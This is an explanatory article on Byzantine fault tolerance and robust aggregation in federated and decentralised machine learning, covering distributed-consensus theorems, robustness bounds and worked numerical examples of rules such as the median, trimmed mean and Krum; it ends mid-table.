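# Fault isolation and robustness in decentralised machine learning networks

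## How do learning networks combine updates, and what can go wrong?

In decentralised machine learning, many machines train one model, each holding part of the data, the computing power or the model itself. Training adjusts the model's parameters, a long list of numbers, in small steps. Each step is based on a gradient, which measures how the model's error on a batch of examples would change if each parameter moved slightly. Every participant computes changes from its own data and sends them as an update, and an aggregation rule, most often an average, combines the updates into one. Averaging lets each participant benefit from data it has never seen, but it also spreads the output of a broken or hostile machine to every copy of the model. In this field, robustness means that the shared result stays close to what the correctly working machines would have produced by themselves. Fault isolation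 means that the damage stays inside the machine or group where it arose.

The machines may belong to one company or to strangers. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) focuses on phones, whose photos and typed text are often too private to collect in one place. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports a language model of 72 billion parameters that volunteers' machines trained over the internet, with no list of approved participants. Below, n is the number of participants and f is the number of faulty ones.

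### Averaging through a server

In federated averaging, the method that McMahan and colleagues introduced, a central server runs each round. It sends the current model θ(t) to a random selection of participants. Each of them trains its copy on its own data, for one or more passes, and returns the result θᵢ(t+1). The server then averages:

θ(t+1) = Σᵢ (mᵢ / m) θᵢ(t+1)

Here mᵢ is the number of training examples that participant i holds and m is the total, so a participant with twice the data has twice the weight. If the server relies on participants to report mᵢ, a participant can also distort the result by reporting a false count. When every participant takes one gradient step on all its data, averaging the models gives the same result as averaging the gradients, which is why "update" can mean either.

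To test whether averaging trained models works, McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small digit-recognition networks on separate data and averaged each pair. The averaged model was better than either network when both had the same random starting point, but bad when their starting points differed. Federated averaging therefore begins every round from a common model, so any fault in that model reaches every participant. The paper excluded participants that "never respond or send corrupted updates" from its scope.

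### Gossip between peers

Gossip averaging does without the server. Each participant is a node in a network and exchanges parameters only with its neighbours. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, give the standard update for node i:

θᵢ(t+1) = θᵢ(t) − η Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (θᵢ(t) − θⱼ(t))

The edge weight wᵢⱼ sets how strongly nodes i and j influence each other, and is zero where no link exists. The step size η sets how far a node moves in one exchange. With edge weights of 1 and η = 1/3, a node at 1.0 with neighbours at 1.1 and 1.2 moves to 1.1, the average of the three values. *A Unified Theory of Decentralized SGD with Changing Topology and Local Updates* (Koloskova, Loizou and colleagues, 2020) describes training in which each node first takes a gradient step on its own data and then mixes with its neighbours.

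How fast the nodes converge depends on the shape of the network. The Laplacian matrix describes that shape, with −wᵢⱼ as its off-diagonal entries and the total edge weight at each node on its diagonal. Its second-smallest eigenvalue μ₂, the algebraic connectivity, is small when the network is easy to cut in two. If every node is honest and η is small enough, each exchange multiplies the total squared distance from the common average by at most 1 − ημ₂. Koloskova and colleagues give the corresponding rates for familiar shapes. A network with every possible link reaches the average in one exchange, while the rate falls in proportion to 1/n on a grid that wraps round at its edges and to 1/n² on a ring.

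According to *Optimizing Stochastic Gradient Push under Broadcast Communications* (2026), mixing alone often cannot reach the plain average when the weights are asymmetric, so some nodes count for more than others.

Federated averaging fits the same mathematics. Its messages pass through a central server, but *DICE* (2025) points out that the arithmetic is that of a network in which every participant is linked to every other with equal weight. One exchange is enough to spread an update, good or bad, to all participants.

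### Pseudo-gradients after many local steps

Large language models raise a problem of cost. Conventional training exchanges gradients at every step, and *Understanding Stability of Outer Nesterov Momentum on Stochastic Pseudo-Gradients* (2026) counts that communication among the main drivers of expense at scale. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, let each participant take about 500 local steps before it communicates. The participant then sends its pseudo-gradient, the difference between the shared model it started from and the copy it ended with. The average is

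Δ(t) = (1/n) Σᵢ (θ(t−1) − θᵢ(t))

and a second, "outer" optimiser applies it to the shared model. If that optimiser simply subtracts Δ(t), the result is federated averaging with equal weights. DiLoCo uses Nesterov momentum instead, which keeps a running memory v of past rounds. *SNOO* (2025) writes out the two steps, here with outer learning rate α and momentum β:

v(t) = β v(t−1) + Δ(t)

θ(t) = θ(t−1) − α (β v(t) + Δ(t))

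The memory lets one bad pseudo-gradient keep moving the model for many rounds, even after the participant that sent it disconnects. Suppose one round's average contains an error e. By these formulas, the error moves the model by α(1+β)e in that round, αβ²e in the next, αβ³e in the one after, and so on, for a total of αe/(1−β) if later updates don't counteract it. With β = 0.9, the total is 10αe, of which only 1.9αe arrives in the round where the fault occurred.

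A model can also be split across machines. In pipeline parallelism, each machine holds some of the layers and passes its outputs to the next. A fault in one machine corrupts the next machine's inputs before there is any update to average.

### Classes of fault

The mildest failure is a crash fault, in which a participant works correctly until it stops and then sends nothing further. *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning* (Yang, Gang and Bajwa, 2019) contrasts this with a Byzantine fault, in which a participant may send anything and may collude with others. The cause may be malice or malfunction. In a peer network, a Byzantine participant may also send different messages to different neighbours.

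Two further classes of fault matter in practice, silent data corruption and bad local data. Silent data corruption is a hardware error that produces wrong numbers without raising an error. Douillard and colleagues described a similar problem when they warned that more devices per training step mean more chances of a failure that halts the run or introduces "subtle numerical issues". Bad local data includes mislabelled examples, readings from a miscalibrated sensor and planted records. In this case the machine computes correctly, but on bad inputs. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) observes that such a participant can hand over its whole dataset and prove that it carried out every computation as the protocol required.

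Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that, in one setting, bad data is no less dangerous than arbitrary messages, even though the attacker has to work through the training procedure. If a user can steer the shared model to some target by sending chosen gradients that settle down over time, then the user can also bring the model as close to that target as they like with a suitable dataset. The proof covers convex losses (those with a single valley) and personalised learning, where each user keeps their own model beside the shared one. It does not cover deep networks. Still, *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) rates data poisoning as the easier attack to mount and the harder one to detect, so any real gap in power may not provide much safety.

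A receiver cannot tell from an update alone how it was produced. Suppose that most participants report values near 1 for some parameter and one reports 1.6. The cause could be a flipped bit, a batch of wrong labels, an attacker who wanted a modest shift, or honest training on unusual data. A missing update is also ambiguous, since a slow link and a dead machine look alike until the late message arrives. Even an ordinary update is little evidence that its sender is working correctly. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) describes an attack in which the faulty participants all copy one honest participant, so no filter can separate the copies from the original.

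Much of the theory treats every fault as Byzantine, meaning that a faulty participant may send anything. It does so because a guarantee against Byzantine faults also covers milder ones, such as sending nothing or sending a corrupted number. The drawback is that the resulting design guards against adversaries who may not exist.

### Honest updates that look odd

Heterogeneity, the difference between honest participants' data, makes updates harder to combine. A phone holds one person's photos and typing, and McMahan and colleagues assumed that no single phone represents the population. Theorists usually measure heterogeneity by the squared distance between one honest participant's gradient and the average honest gradient. Local training widens the gap because each participant drifts towards the model that suits its own data. Koloskova and colleagues note that this model may be far from the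 one that suits everyone.

Plain averaging works fairly well when participants have different data, provided none of them is faulty. Douillard and colleagues trained with eight participants, once with the text divided at random and once with similar texts grouped together. The final perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 15.08 with the random division and 15.02 with the grouped one.

Precautions against bad updates can also suppress good ones. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 20 participants, all honest, on data in which some digits were much rarer than others. When the data was spread evenly across participants, plain averaging reached 98.8 per cent accuracy, and taking the median of each parameter, a common precaution against outliers, reached 97.7. When the data was spread unevenly, averaging still reached 98.8 but the median fell to 80.4, because the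 model learned only the most common digits. This was a small experiment on an easy task, but in general a rule that discounts unusual updates also discounts participants with unusual data. Farhadkhani and colleagues raise an ethical objection too: where people disagree about the right answer, as they do over which posts count as abusive, discarding outliers can amount to discarding minority views.

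### Five numbers

Suppose four honest participants send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 for one parameter, and a faulty one sends 100. The honest mean is 1.05, but the mean of all five is 104.2 / 5 = 20.84, far above every honest value. In general, one faulty value z among n values shifts the plain mean away from the honest mean by (z − honest mean) / n. Adding participants reduces the shift for a given z, but z has no limit, so no number of participants can bound the error.

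Instead of sending 100, a deliberate attacker can send a value that produces whatever mean it wants. Yang and colleagues calculate this value by multiplying the desired mean by the number of participants, n, and subtracting the sum of the honest values. To make the mean 2.0, the fifth participant sends 10 − 4.2 = 5.8. With a thousand participants, it would have to send about 951, and they note that such a large value is likely to expose the attacker.

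The error carries over into the next round. Suppose that the values 0.75, 0.95, 1.15 and 1.35 best fit the honest participants' own data, and that local training moves the shared model halfway to each participant's best-fitting value. Starting from a shared model of 1.05, the honest participants send the four numbers above. Starting from 20.84, the same training produces about 10.8, 10.9, 11.0 and 11.1. What happens in later rounds depends on the faulty participant.

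| Shared value after | Faulty participant sends 100 once, then stops | Faulty participant sends 100 every round |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 20.84 | 20.84 |
| Round 2 | 10.95 | 28.76 |
| Round 3 | 6.00 | 31.92 |
| Round 4 | 3.52 | 33.19 |
| Many rounds | 1.05 | 34.03 |

After a single bad message, the honest participants need eight clean rounds to bring the model back to within 0.1 of where it was. If the fault persists, the model settles at about 34, where their corrections balance the fault's pull. This toy model has one parameter and a smooth path back to the solution, but a deep network has many parameters and no such path. Training a deep network from a badly damaged state is therefore not guaranteed to lead back to the original solution.

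Looking for outliers can also mislead in round 2. The honest updates now cluster around 11. A fifth honest participant that missed the damaged broadcast would train from the old model and send an update near 1.05, which would be correct but look like an outlier.

If peers exchanged the same five numbers directly, the error would take longer to spread. The faulty node can drive a neighbour that takes plain averages to any value, as Gaucher and colleagues note, and that neighbour then passes the error on to its own neighbours.

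### Four different aims

Papers on fault tolerance in learning pursue at least four aims, and success at one says little about the others.

The most modest goal is to keep running. Gossip algorithms do this well. *On Gossip Algorithms for Machine Learning with Pairwise Objectives* (Colin, Bellet and colleagues, 2026) explains that when some devices pause or disconnect, information can still spread by other paths. For large training runs, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) describes a coordinator that merges updates from whichever groups of chips have reported and gives absent groups a weight of zero. A reporting group's weight depends on how much text it has processed and in how many steps. Undetected arithmetic errors change neither number, so a group making them keeps its full weight.

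Agreement means that all honest participants hold the same model. In the example, they all hold 20.84 after round 1. Requiring agreement can also interrupt training. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team argue that conventional training stalls so often because it requires identical parameters on every chip at every step, and their design drops that requirement to keep running.

Robust aggregation guarantees an output within a proven distance of the honest average, even when some inputs are arbitrary. If a receiver cut every value above 2 down to 2, the mean of the five numbers would be 1.24 instead of 20.84. Gaucher and colleagues show that repeated exchanges between peers may bring the honest nodes closer to one another while the bias from faulty neighbours accumulates, so nodes that increasingly agree can still move away from the honest average.

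Isolating a fault requires more than closeness. At 1.24, the fault has still reached every copy of the model, though with a smaller effect, and a small effect in every round may be all an attacker needs. Participants can isolate faults completely by ignoring one another, but then nobody learns from anyone else's data. To learn from others, a participant must accept updates and decide how much influence to give each one without knowing which are faulty.

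## What does distributed computing prove about faulty participants?

Around 1980, researchers in distributed computing asked how machines can agree on one value when some of them may send arbitrary messages. They proved exact limits on how many faulty machines a network can tolerate. Those limits depend on assumptions about messages, clocks and goals, only some of which hold in training runs.

### The one-third bound

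*Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) showed that three processors cannot tolerate a faulty one that sends different values to the other two. Engineers had previously assumed that three processors were enough to tolerate one fault. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) recast the problem as the story that gave Byzantine faults their name.

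A commanding general sends an order to n − 1 lieutenants. Up to f of the n generals are traitors, possibly including the commander. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. The lieutenants can exchange only "oral" messages, whose contents the sender controls entirely, so a traitor can misreport what the commander told him. Lamport and colleagues proved that no method works unless n > 3f, and they gave an algorithm that works whenever that condition holds.

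The smallest impossible case has a commander, two lieutenants and one traitor. Suppose the commander is loyal and orders an attack, but Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that his own order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 must attack, because a loyal commander told him to. Now suppose the commander is the traitor, and he orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. Lieutenant 2 truthfully tells Lieutenant 1 that his order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 has received the same two messages as before, so he must again attack. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must obey the order he received and retreat, so the two loyal lieutenants do different things.

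The same limit applies to larger groups. If some method let 3f generals cope with f traitors, three generals could each simulate f of them and so cope with one traitor, which is impossible.

With four generals, one extra exchange is enough to handle one traitor. Each lieutenant tells the others what he received, and each takes the majority. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, every loyal lieutenant has two true reports and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they end up with the same three reports and reach the same conclusion. More traitors require exchanges nested inside exchanges. Under Lamport and colleagues' recursion, delivering one order among ten generals with up to three traitors takes 9 + 72 + 504 + 3,024 = 3,609 messages. Later protocols need far fewer, but when each message carries a whole model update, even a few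 extra copies add a lot of traffic.

Signatures make lying harder. If nobody can forge a loyal general's signature or alter a signed message unnoticed, Lieutenant 2 can no longer invent a "retreat" order from a loyal commander, and a commander who signs two different orders reveals himself as a traitor. Lamport and colleagues proved that signatures let loyal lieutenants agree on one sender's order, however many traitors there are. When participants instead choose among many participants' values by majority, the honest values must still outnumber the faulty ones. Pease and colleagues state that 2f + 1 processors are enough when messages carry signatures.

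All of these results assume that every message arrives, that its receiver knows who sent it, and that a receiver can detect when a message is missing. Machines in one data centre come close to meeting these assumptions, but phones and volunteers' computers do not. If a broken link cannot be distinguished from a broken machine, both have to count towards f. Knowing who sent a message also helps little if one operator can register under many names.

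The one-third bound does not apply to federated averaging with a trustworthy server. The server holds a single copy of each update and sends everyone the same result, so a faulty participant cannot send different updates to different receivers. The bound does apply when peers exchange updates directly, or when replicated servers have to agree on what arrived.

### Slow machines and dead machines

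The algorithms for the generals work in rounds, and each round needs a deadline after which a message that has not arrived counts as missing. In an asynchronous network, no deadline is safe because messages may take any length of time. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985) that no deterministic protocol in such a network can guarantee that the machines will ever agree on a single bit if even one of them might crash. The theorem holds even if no machine lies and the network eventually delivers every message intact. The machines have no synchronised clocks and cannot tell a dead machine from a slow one.

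The proof follows the protocol's undecided states, those from which it could still end in either 0 or 1. At least one starting state must be undecided. The starting states can be lined up so that neighbours differ in only one machine's input. If every starting state already determined the outcome, a state that leads to 0 would somewhere be next to one that leads to 1. If the machine whose input differs stays silent, the others cannot tell the two states apart, but they must still decide because the silent machine may have crashed. They would reach the same decision from both states, which contradicts the assumption that one leads to 0 and the other to 1.

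Fischer and colleagues then show that from any undecided state, some order of events delivers the longest-waiting message and still leaves the outcome open. Repeating this step gives an endless run in which every message arrives and no machine crashes, yet none of them reaches a decision. This can happen without a crash because the possibility of one means the machines can't simply wait for one another.

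Two common ways round the theorem are timing assumptions, which allow a machine to give up on a silent neighbour after a deadline, and randomness, which lets machines toss coins when their votes are split. Coin tosses lead to agreement with probability 1, but no fixed number of rounds guarantees it. Training systems usually set deadlines. A deadline that is too short excludes honest participants on slow connections, who may also have unusual data.

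The theorem also covers only the part of machine learning where all participants must make the same decision, such as which updates count in this round or which saved model to restart from. Peers that average numbers often have an easier problem, because they can tolerate small differences between their copies.

### Agreeing approximately

Dolev, Lynch and colleagues, in *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1986), dropped the requirement of identical results. Each participant starts with a real number. All honest participants must finish within a chosen distance ε of one another, and each result must lie between the smallest and largest honest starting values. In every round of their method, each participant:

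- sends its current value to everyone
- discards the f largest and f smallest values it has received
- keeps the smallest remaining value and every f-th value after it, and moves to the average of those it kept

Discarding f values at each end guarantees that no faulty value outside the honest range survives.

The five numbers from the previous section illustrate the method. Four honest participants hold 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and the faulty one sends 100 to two of them and −100 to the other two. A participant that receives 100 discards it along with 0.9 and moves to the average of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which is 1.1. A participant that receives −100 discards it along with 1.2 and moves to 1.0. The gap between the highest and lowest honest values falls from 0.3 to 0.1 in one round, and to about 0.03 in the next. In general, each round divides the gap by at least the number of values kept, which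 is three here.

If the faulty participant sends 100 to everyone, all four honest participants move to 1.1 at once. They agree and stay inside the honest range, but the honest average was 1.05. In the toy training model of the previous section, an attacker who repeats this every round holds the shared value at 1.15 instead of 1.05. That is much closer to 1.05 than the 34.03 that plain averaging gave, but the error never goes away.

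The one-third bound also applies to approximate agreement. Lamport and colleagues proved that generals who need only attack within ten minutes of one another still need n > 3f. But approximate agreement is possible even when messages can take any length of time, a condition under which Fischer and colleagues had proved that exact agreement cannot be guaranteed. A participant in such a network can wait for only n − f values, since the other f may never come, and up to f of the values it does receive may be faulty. The method of Dolev and colleagues for this case needs n > 5f. Vaidya and Garg, in *Byzantine Vector Consensus in Complete Graphs* (2013), credit Abraham, Amit and Dolev with a later method that needs only n > 3f.

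### From one number to a million

An update is a vector with one entry for each of the model's d parameters. The natural extension of "between the honest values" to vectors is the convex hull of the honest vectors, which contains all their weighted averages with non-negative weights that add up to 1. Agreeing on each entry separately can give a result outside the hull. In an example from Vaidya and Garg, three honest participants hold the probability vectors (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) and (1/6, 1/6, 2/3). Separate agreement on each entry may produce (1/6, 1/6, 1/6). Each entry is within the honest range for its position, but the entries add up to one half instead of 1, so the vector is outside the hull.

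Staying inside the hull requires more participants as d grows. With one possible fault, nobody knows whose vector to ignore, so the result must lie in the hull of the remaining vectors whichever one is left out. If three participants' vectors form the corners of a triangle, leaving out each in turn gives the three sides, and no point lies on all three. Four participants are enough in two dimensions, but in three dimensions their vectors can form the corners of a pyramid, and no point lies on all four faces. The same problem recurs with each added parameter, which allows one more corner.

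Vaidya and Garg proved the exact requirements for networks in which every participant can reach every other. In "simple iterative" methods, participants repeatedly exchange only their current vectors and average what they receive.

| Type of agreement | Participants needed | One fault, one parameter | One fault, a million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, with deadlines | The larger of 3f + 1 and (d + 1)f + 1 | 4 | 1,000,002 |
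| Approximate, without deadlines | (d + 2)f + 1 | 4 | 1,000,003 |
| Simple iterative, with deadlines | (d + 2)f + 1 | 4 | 1,000,003 |
| Simple iterative, without deadlines | (d + 4)f + 1 | 6 | 1,000,005 |

A million parameters is tiny for a language model, and a model the size of Covenant-72B would need more than 72 billion participants to tolerate one faulty participant in this sense. The computation is also infeasible. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2020), in *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle (Decentralized, Byzantine, Heterogeneous, Asynchronous and Nonconvex Learning)*, point out that an earlier method for vectors needs about nᵈ local computations per round. With ten participants and a million parameters, the number of computations is about 1 followed by a million zeros.

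Learning systems therefore need a weaker guarantee than keeping the result inside the convex hull of the honest inputs. One option is to keep each parameter within its own honest range, which requires only n > 3f, however many parameters there are. Another is to keep the result within some distance of the honest average. Either option may sacrifice less than it appears to. A hull guarantee is valuable when every point between good answers is also good, as with lists of probabilities. This need not be true of deep networks. McMahan and colleagues averaged two networks that had started from different parameters, and the result was bad even though it lay in the middle of the hull.

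### Unanimous and wrong

Engineers often use exact agreement in state machine replication, where several machines run copies of the same deterministic program and agree on the order of its inputs. Honest copies then produce identical outputs, so the majority can detect and overrule a faulty copy whose output differs. An operator could run an aggregation server this way to protect against one copy that miscalculates the average.

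Replication does not help against an update that was already harmful when it arrived. In the five-number example, every copy of the server receives the value 100 and computes a mean of 20.84, so the vote is unanimous. Lamport and colleagues similarly warned that a faulty sensor may supply meaningless values, and that agreement guarantees only that all processors use the same ones. For important inputs, they recommended several devices that measure the same thing, such as more than one radar.

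Machine learning rarely has an equivalent of the second radar. Honest participants send different updates, so a vote can't identify a single right answer. An operator can create redundancy by giving several machines the same batch of examples and comparing their gradients. This multiplies the computation required, and it checks the arithmetic but not the examples. If the batch contains planted records, every machine will correctly compute the same harmful gradient. The comparison will also miss a software bug that all the machines share.

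### When the honest optimum is recoverable

Since agreement does not make an update good, some researchers have asked a question closer to learning. Suppose each participant i has a loss function Lᵢ(θ), which measures how badly the model θ fits its data. When can a network find the exact θ that minimises the total loss of the honest participants, despite up to f faulty ones? *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* (2021) credits Gupta and Vaidya with the condition that answers this, 2f-redundancy. It requires that

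arg min Σ_{i∈T} Lᵢ(θ) = arg min Σ_{i∈S} Lᵢ(θ)

for every group S of n − f participants and every smaller group T within S that has at least n − 2f members. In words, removing any f participants from such a group must leave its best model unchanged. According to *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (2021), exact recovery is possible if this condition holds and impossible if it doesn't.

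The toy example shows why the condition is necessary. Let each honest participant's loss be the squared distance from the value that best fits its data, and let those values be 0.75, 0.95, 1.15 and 1.35, as before. The honest optimum is their mean, 1.05. Suppose the added faulty participant behaves like an honest one whose best value is 0.95. The five values are then 0.75, 0.95, 0.95, 1.15 and 1.35, and the right answer is still 1.05. But the same values would appear if the participant with 1.35 were faulty and the other four honest, and the right answer would then be 0.95. An algorithm cannot distinguish the two cases, so it cannot return the right answer in both. The condition fails here because removing the participant with 1.35 from the honest four moves their optimum from 1.05 to 0.95.

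A network designed to tolerate f faulty participants therefore cannot guarantee that it will learn anything known to f or fewer honest participants. If three hospitals out of thirty hold all the cases of a rare disease, and the network must tolerate three faulty participants, it cannot distinguish those hospitals from three colluding liars. Designers can lower f to protect rare knowledge, but the network then tolerates fewer attackers.

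Some learning systems come close to meeting the condition. *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Federated Local SGD under 2f-Redundancy* (2021) notes that it holds trivially when all participants draw their data from the same distribution. This is roughly true of a company that shuffles one large collection of text across its own machines, but not of a network of phones. Even shuffled data doesn't give exact redundancy, because each machine has a finite sample, so its best model differs slightly from the others'. *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* says that noise makes exact redundancy hard to achieve, and instead requires only a result within some distance of the honest optimum.

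The matching condition, (2f, ε)-redundancy, allows the best models of the two groups S and T to differ by up to ε. For the four honest participants in the toy example, the largest such difference is 0.1. The survey reports that this looser condition is necessary and sufficient for a deterministic algorithm to come close to a true minimum, and that ε determines how close.

The theorem shows what is possible in principle, which may not be practical. It concerns whether the participants' losses contain enough information, while training uses only the gradients at the points it visits. For peer networks, *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Decentralized Optimization under Minimal Redundancy* (2020) proves that one algorithm finds the exact optimum, but only with extra assumptions about the losses and a positive "fault-tolerance margin" on top of 2f-redundancy. For deep networks, the goal of finding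 the exact optimum is itself doubtful, because their losses have many local minima and ordinary training is not guaranteed to find the lowest one even when every participant is honest.

### Learning as averaging agreement

El-Mhamdi and colleagues drop the exact optimum and ask what a peer network can achieve when participants' data differs, messages have no deadline and losses may have many valleys. Their answer is that learning under these conditions is exactly as hard as a simpler task they call averaging agreement. Each honest node starts with a vector. Let D be the largest distance between any two honest vectors. For a constant C and any chosen N, a deterministic solution must guarantee that the nodes finish with

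largest distance between honest vectors ≤ D / 2ᴺ

distance between the old and new honest averages ≤ C · D

The nodes can get arbitrarily close to one another, but their average may drift by up to C times the original spread. Because the result need not stay in the convex hull, El-Mhamdi and colleagues can lower the requirement from n > (d + 2)f to n > 3f.

To learn using averaging agreement, the nodes run it on their gradients and take a training step with the result. They also run it regularly on their models, so that the copies do not drift apart. Conversely, averaging is itself a simple learning problem. Gaucher and colleagues note that if each node's loss is the squared distance from its own vector, the model that minimises the average loss is the average vector.

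The guarantee for learning has the same constant C. Let K be the largest difference between any two honest nodes' true gradients at the same model. The honest nodes finish with nearly identical models, at a point where the gradient of their average loss has a typical size of at most about C · K. A gradient of zero would mean the honest nodes had reached a flat point, where small changes no longer reduce their average loss. The theorem doesn't establish whether that flat point is a good model, and neither does most theory about deep networks without faults.

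El-Mhamdi and colleagues also prove that, without deadlines, no algorithm can guarantee a C below 2f/h, where h = n − f is the number of honest nodes. With 100 nodes, this limit is about 0.22 if 10 are faulty and about 0.99 if 33 are. In the second case, the remaining gradient could be almost as large as the largest disagreement between honest nodes. Longer training cannot remove this error, because it comes from differences between the honest nodes' data.

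One algorithm averages the group of received vectors that lie closest together. It needs n ≥ 6f + 1, and when nearly all nodes are honest, its C is within a constant factor of the best possible. A second algorithm needs only n ≥ 3f + 1. It uses a broadcast protocol that stops a sender from giving different values to different receivers, then discards extreme values for each parameter and averages the rest. In tests with three image-recognition networks, the first algorithm slowed training by a factor of at most 1.7 when nodes had similar data, and by almost three times as much when their data differed. The second made training more than ten times slower.

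The theorem's assumptions that messages may be late and that Byzantine nodes may have complete information suit real networks well. Other assumptions are harder to meet. Nodes must be able to verify each message's sender and reach every other node, although Gaucher and colleagues extend the one-third bound to sparse networks. The losses must also be smooth, meaning that gradients change at a limited rate as the model changes, and many deep networks satisfy this only approximately.

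The most demanding assumption is in the definition of K, which is the largest disagreement over all possible models, including those that training would never reach. Suppose two nodes have losses (θ − 1)² and 2(θ − 1)². Both losses are lowest at θ = 1, so the nodes have the same best model, but their gradients differ by 2|θ − 1|, which grows without limit as θ moves away from 1. K is therefore infinite and the guarantee is vacuous.

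## How does robust aggregation limit a flawed update?

A trusted server can limit a flawed update by replacing the plain average with a rule that gives outlying values less influence. Suppose each participant i sends an update xᵢ, a vector of d numbers, and up to f of the n updates may be arbitrary, but the server isn't told which. Agreement is automatic with a single server, so the goal is a result close to the average of the honest updates.

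### Five rules

The coordinate-wise median treats each parameter separately. It sorts the n values received for a parameter and returns the middle one:

[F(x₁, …, xₙ)]ₖ = median([x₁]ₖ, …, [xₙ]ₖ)

Here [xᵢ]ₖ is participant i's value for parameter k. If fewer than half the values are faulty, the median must lie within the range of the honest values.

The trimmed mean also works parameter by parameter. It discards the f largest and f smallest values, as Dolev and colleagues did, and averages all the rest:

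[F(x₁, …, xₙ)]ₖ = (1 / (n − 2f)) Σⱼ x₍ⱼ₎ₖ, for j from f + 1 to n − f

where x₍ⱼ₎ₖ is the j-th smallest value of parameter k.

The geometric median treats each update as a single point and finds the point with the smallest total distance to all of them:

F(x₁, …, xₙ) = arg min_v Σᵢ ‖v − xᵢ‖

Every update pulls on the geometric median with the same force, however far away it lies, so a minority cannot move the result without limit. With one parameter, the geometric median is the ordinary median, but with several it can differ a lot from the coordinate-wise median. If three honest participants send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), which leaves the model unchanged, while the geometric median is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the same as the plain mean.

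Krum returns one of the updates it received. In the version that Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023) analyse in *Fixing by Mixing*, each update has a score based on its n − f nearest updates, including itself. If Nᵢ is that group, the score is

s(xᵢ) = (1 / (n − f)) Σ_{j∈Nᵢ} ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²

and Krum returns the update with the lowest score. MultiKrum averages the m updates with the lowest scores, where m can be as large as n − f.

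All five rules can work whenever f is less than n/2, but their guarantees weaken as f approaches that limit. The trimmed mean, Krum and MultiKrum also need a value for f in advance, and setting it too low can let faulty updates distort the result. If the server allows for one faulty participant and receives 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 100 and 100, the trimmed mean is about 34. The median needs no estimate of f and returns 1.1 for the same values.

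In the running example, four honest participants send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, whose mean is 1.05. The server allows for one faulty participant.

| Rule | Faulty value 100 | Faulty value 0.5 | Faulty value 0.81 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 20.84 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Median or geometric median | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Krum | 1.0 or 1.1 (tie) | 1.0 or 1.1 (tie) | 1.0 |
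| MultiKrum, m = 4 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

When the flawed update is 100, every rule does far better than the plain mean. A flawed update of 0.5 is more plausible, and it pulls the median and the trimmed mean below the honest average. The server cannot detect that 1.0 is a worse answer than 1.05.

MultiKrum recovers 1.05 exactly in the first two cases because it leaves out the faulty value. It does worse when the faulty value is 0.81, which lies slightly closer to the other updates than the honest 1.2 does. MultiKrum therefore keeps 0.81 and drops 1.2, giving an error of about 0.10, twice that of the plain mean.

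### Distance from the honest average

Single examples cannot show how a rule behaves against every possible attack. Allouah and colleagues therefore define (f, κ)-robustness. A rule F has this property if, for all possible updates and every group S of n − f participants,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (1 / |S|) Σ_{i∈S} ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖²

where x̄_S is the average of the updates in S. In words, the squared distance between the result and the honest average is at most κ times the variance of the honest updates. The condition covers every group S because any group of that size could be the honest one.

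The variance of the four honest values is 0.0125. With a faulty value of 0.5, the median's squared error is 0.0025, or 0.2 times the variance. With a faulty value of 0.81, MultiKrum's squared error is about 0.76 times the variance. A valid κ must hold for every possible input, so it is at least as large as any such ratio.

No rule can have a κ below f / (n − 2f), which is one third for n = 5 and f = 1. Suppose four participants send 0 and one sends 1. The four zeros may be the honest group. Their variance is zero, so the definition allows no error and the rule must return 0. But the honest group may instead be three zeros and the 1, with a mean of 0.25 and a variance of 0.1875. The rule receives the same values in both cases, so it still returns 0. Its squared error is then 0.0625, one third of the variance, so κ must be at least one third. To protect against faulty participants, the server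 must therefore be ready to overrule an honest participant with unusual data.

A rule that satisfies the definition with κ = 1 also satisfies it with κ = 10, so a large published κ may reflect a loose proof. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) removes this ambiguity by defining κ* as the smallest value that works for a given rule, which is the worst possible ratio of squared error to honest variance. κ* can be difficult to calculate. The paper calls it "an" optimal notion of robustness because users might want other things besides closeness to the honest average.

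Using this definition, they gave the first proof that MultiKrum is robust, although practitioners already preferred it to Krum. They also narrowed the known range for Krum. The table combines their bounds with those of Allouah and colleagues, calculated for 100 participants. In the column on computation, ε is the accuracy to which the server computes the geometric median.

| Rule | Computation grows with | κ* with 1 faulty | κ* with 10 faulty |
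|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum for any rule | | 0.010 | 0.125 |
| Trimmed mean | dn log n | at most 0.062 | at most 0.84 |
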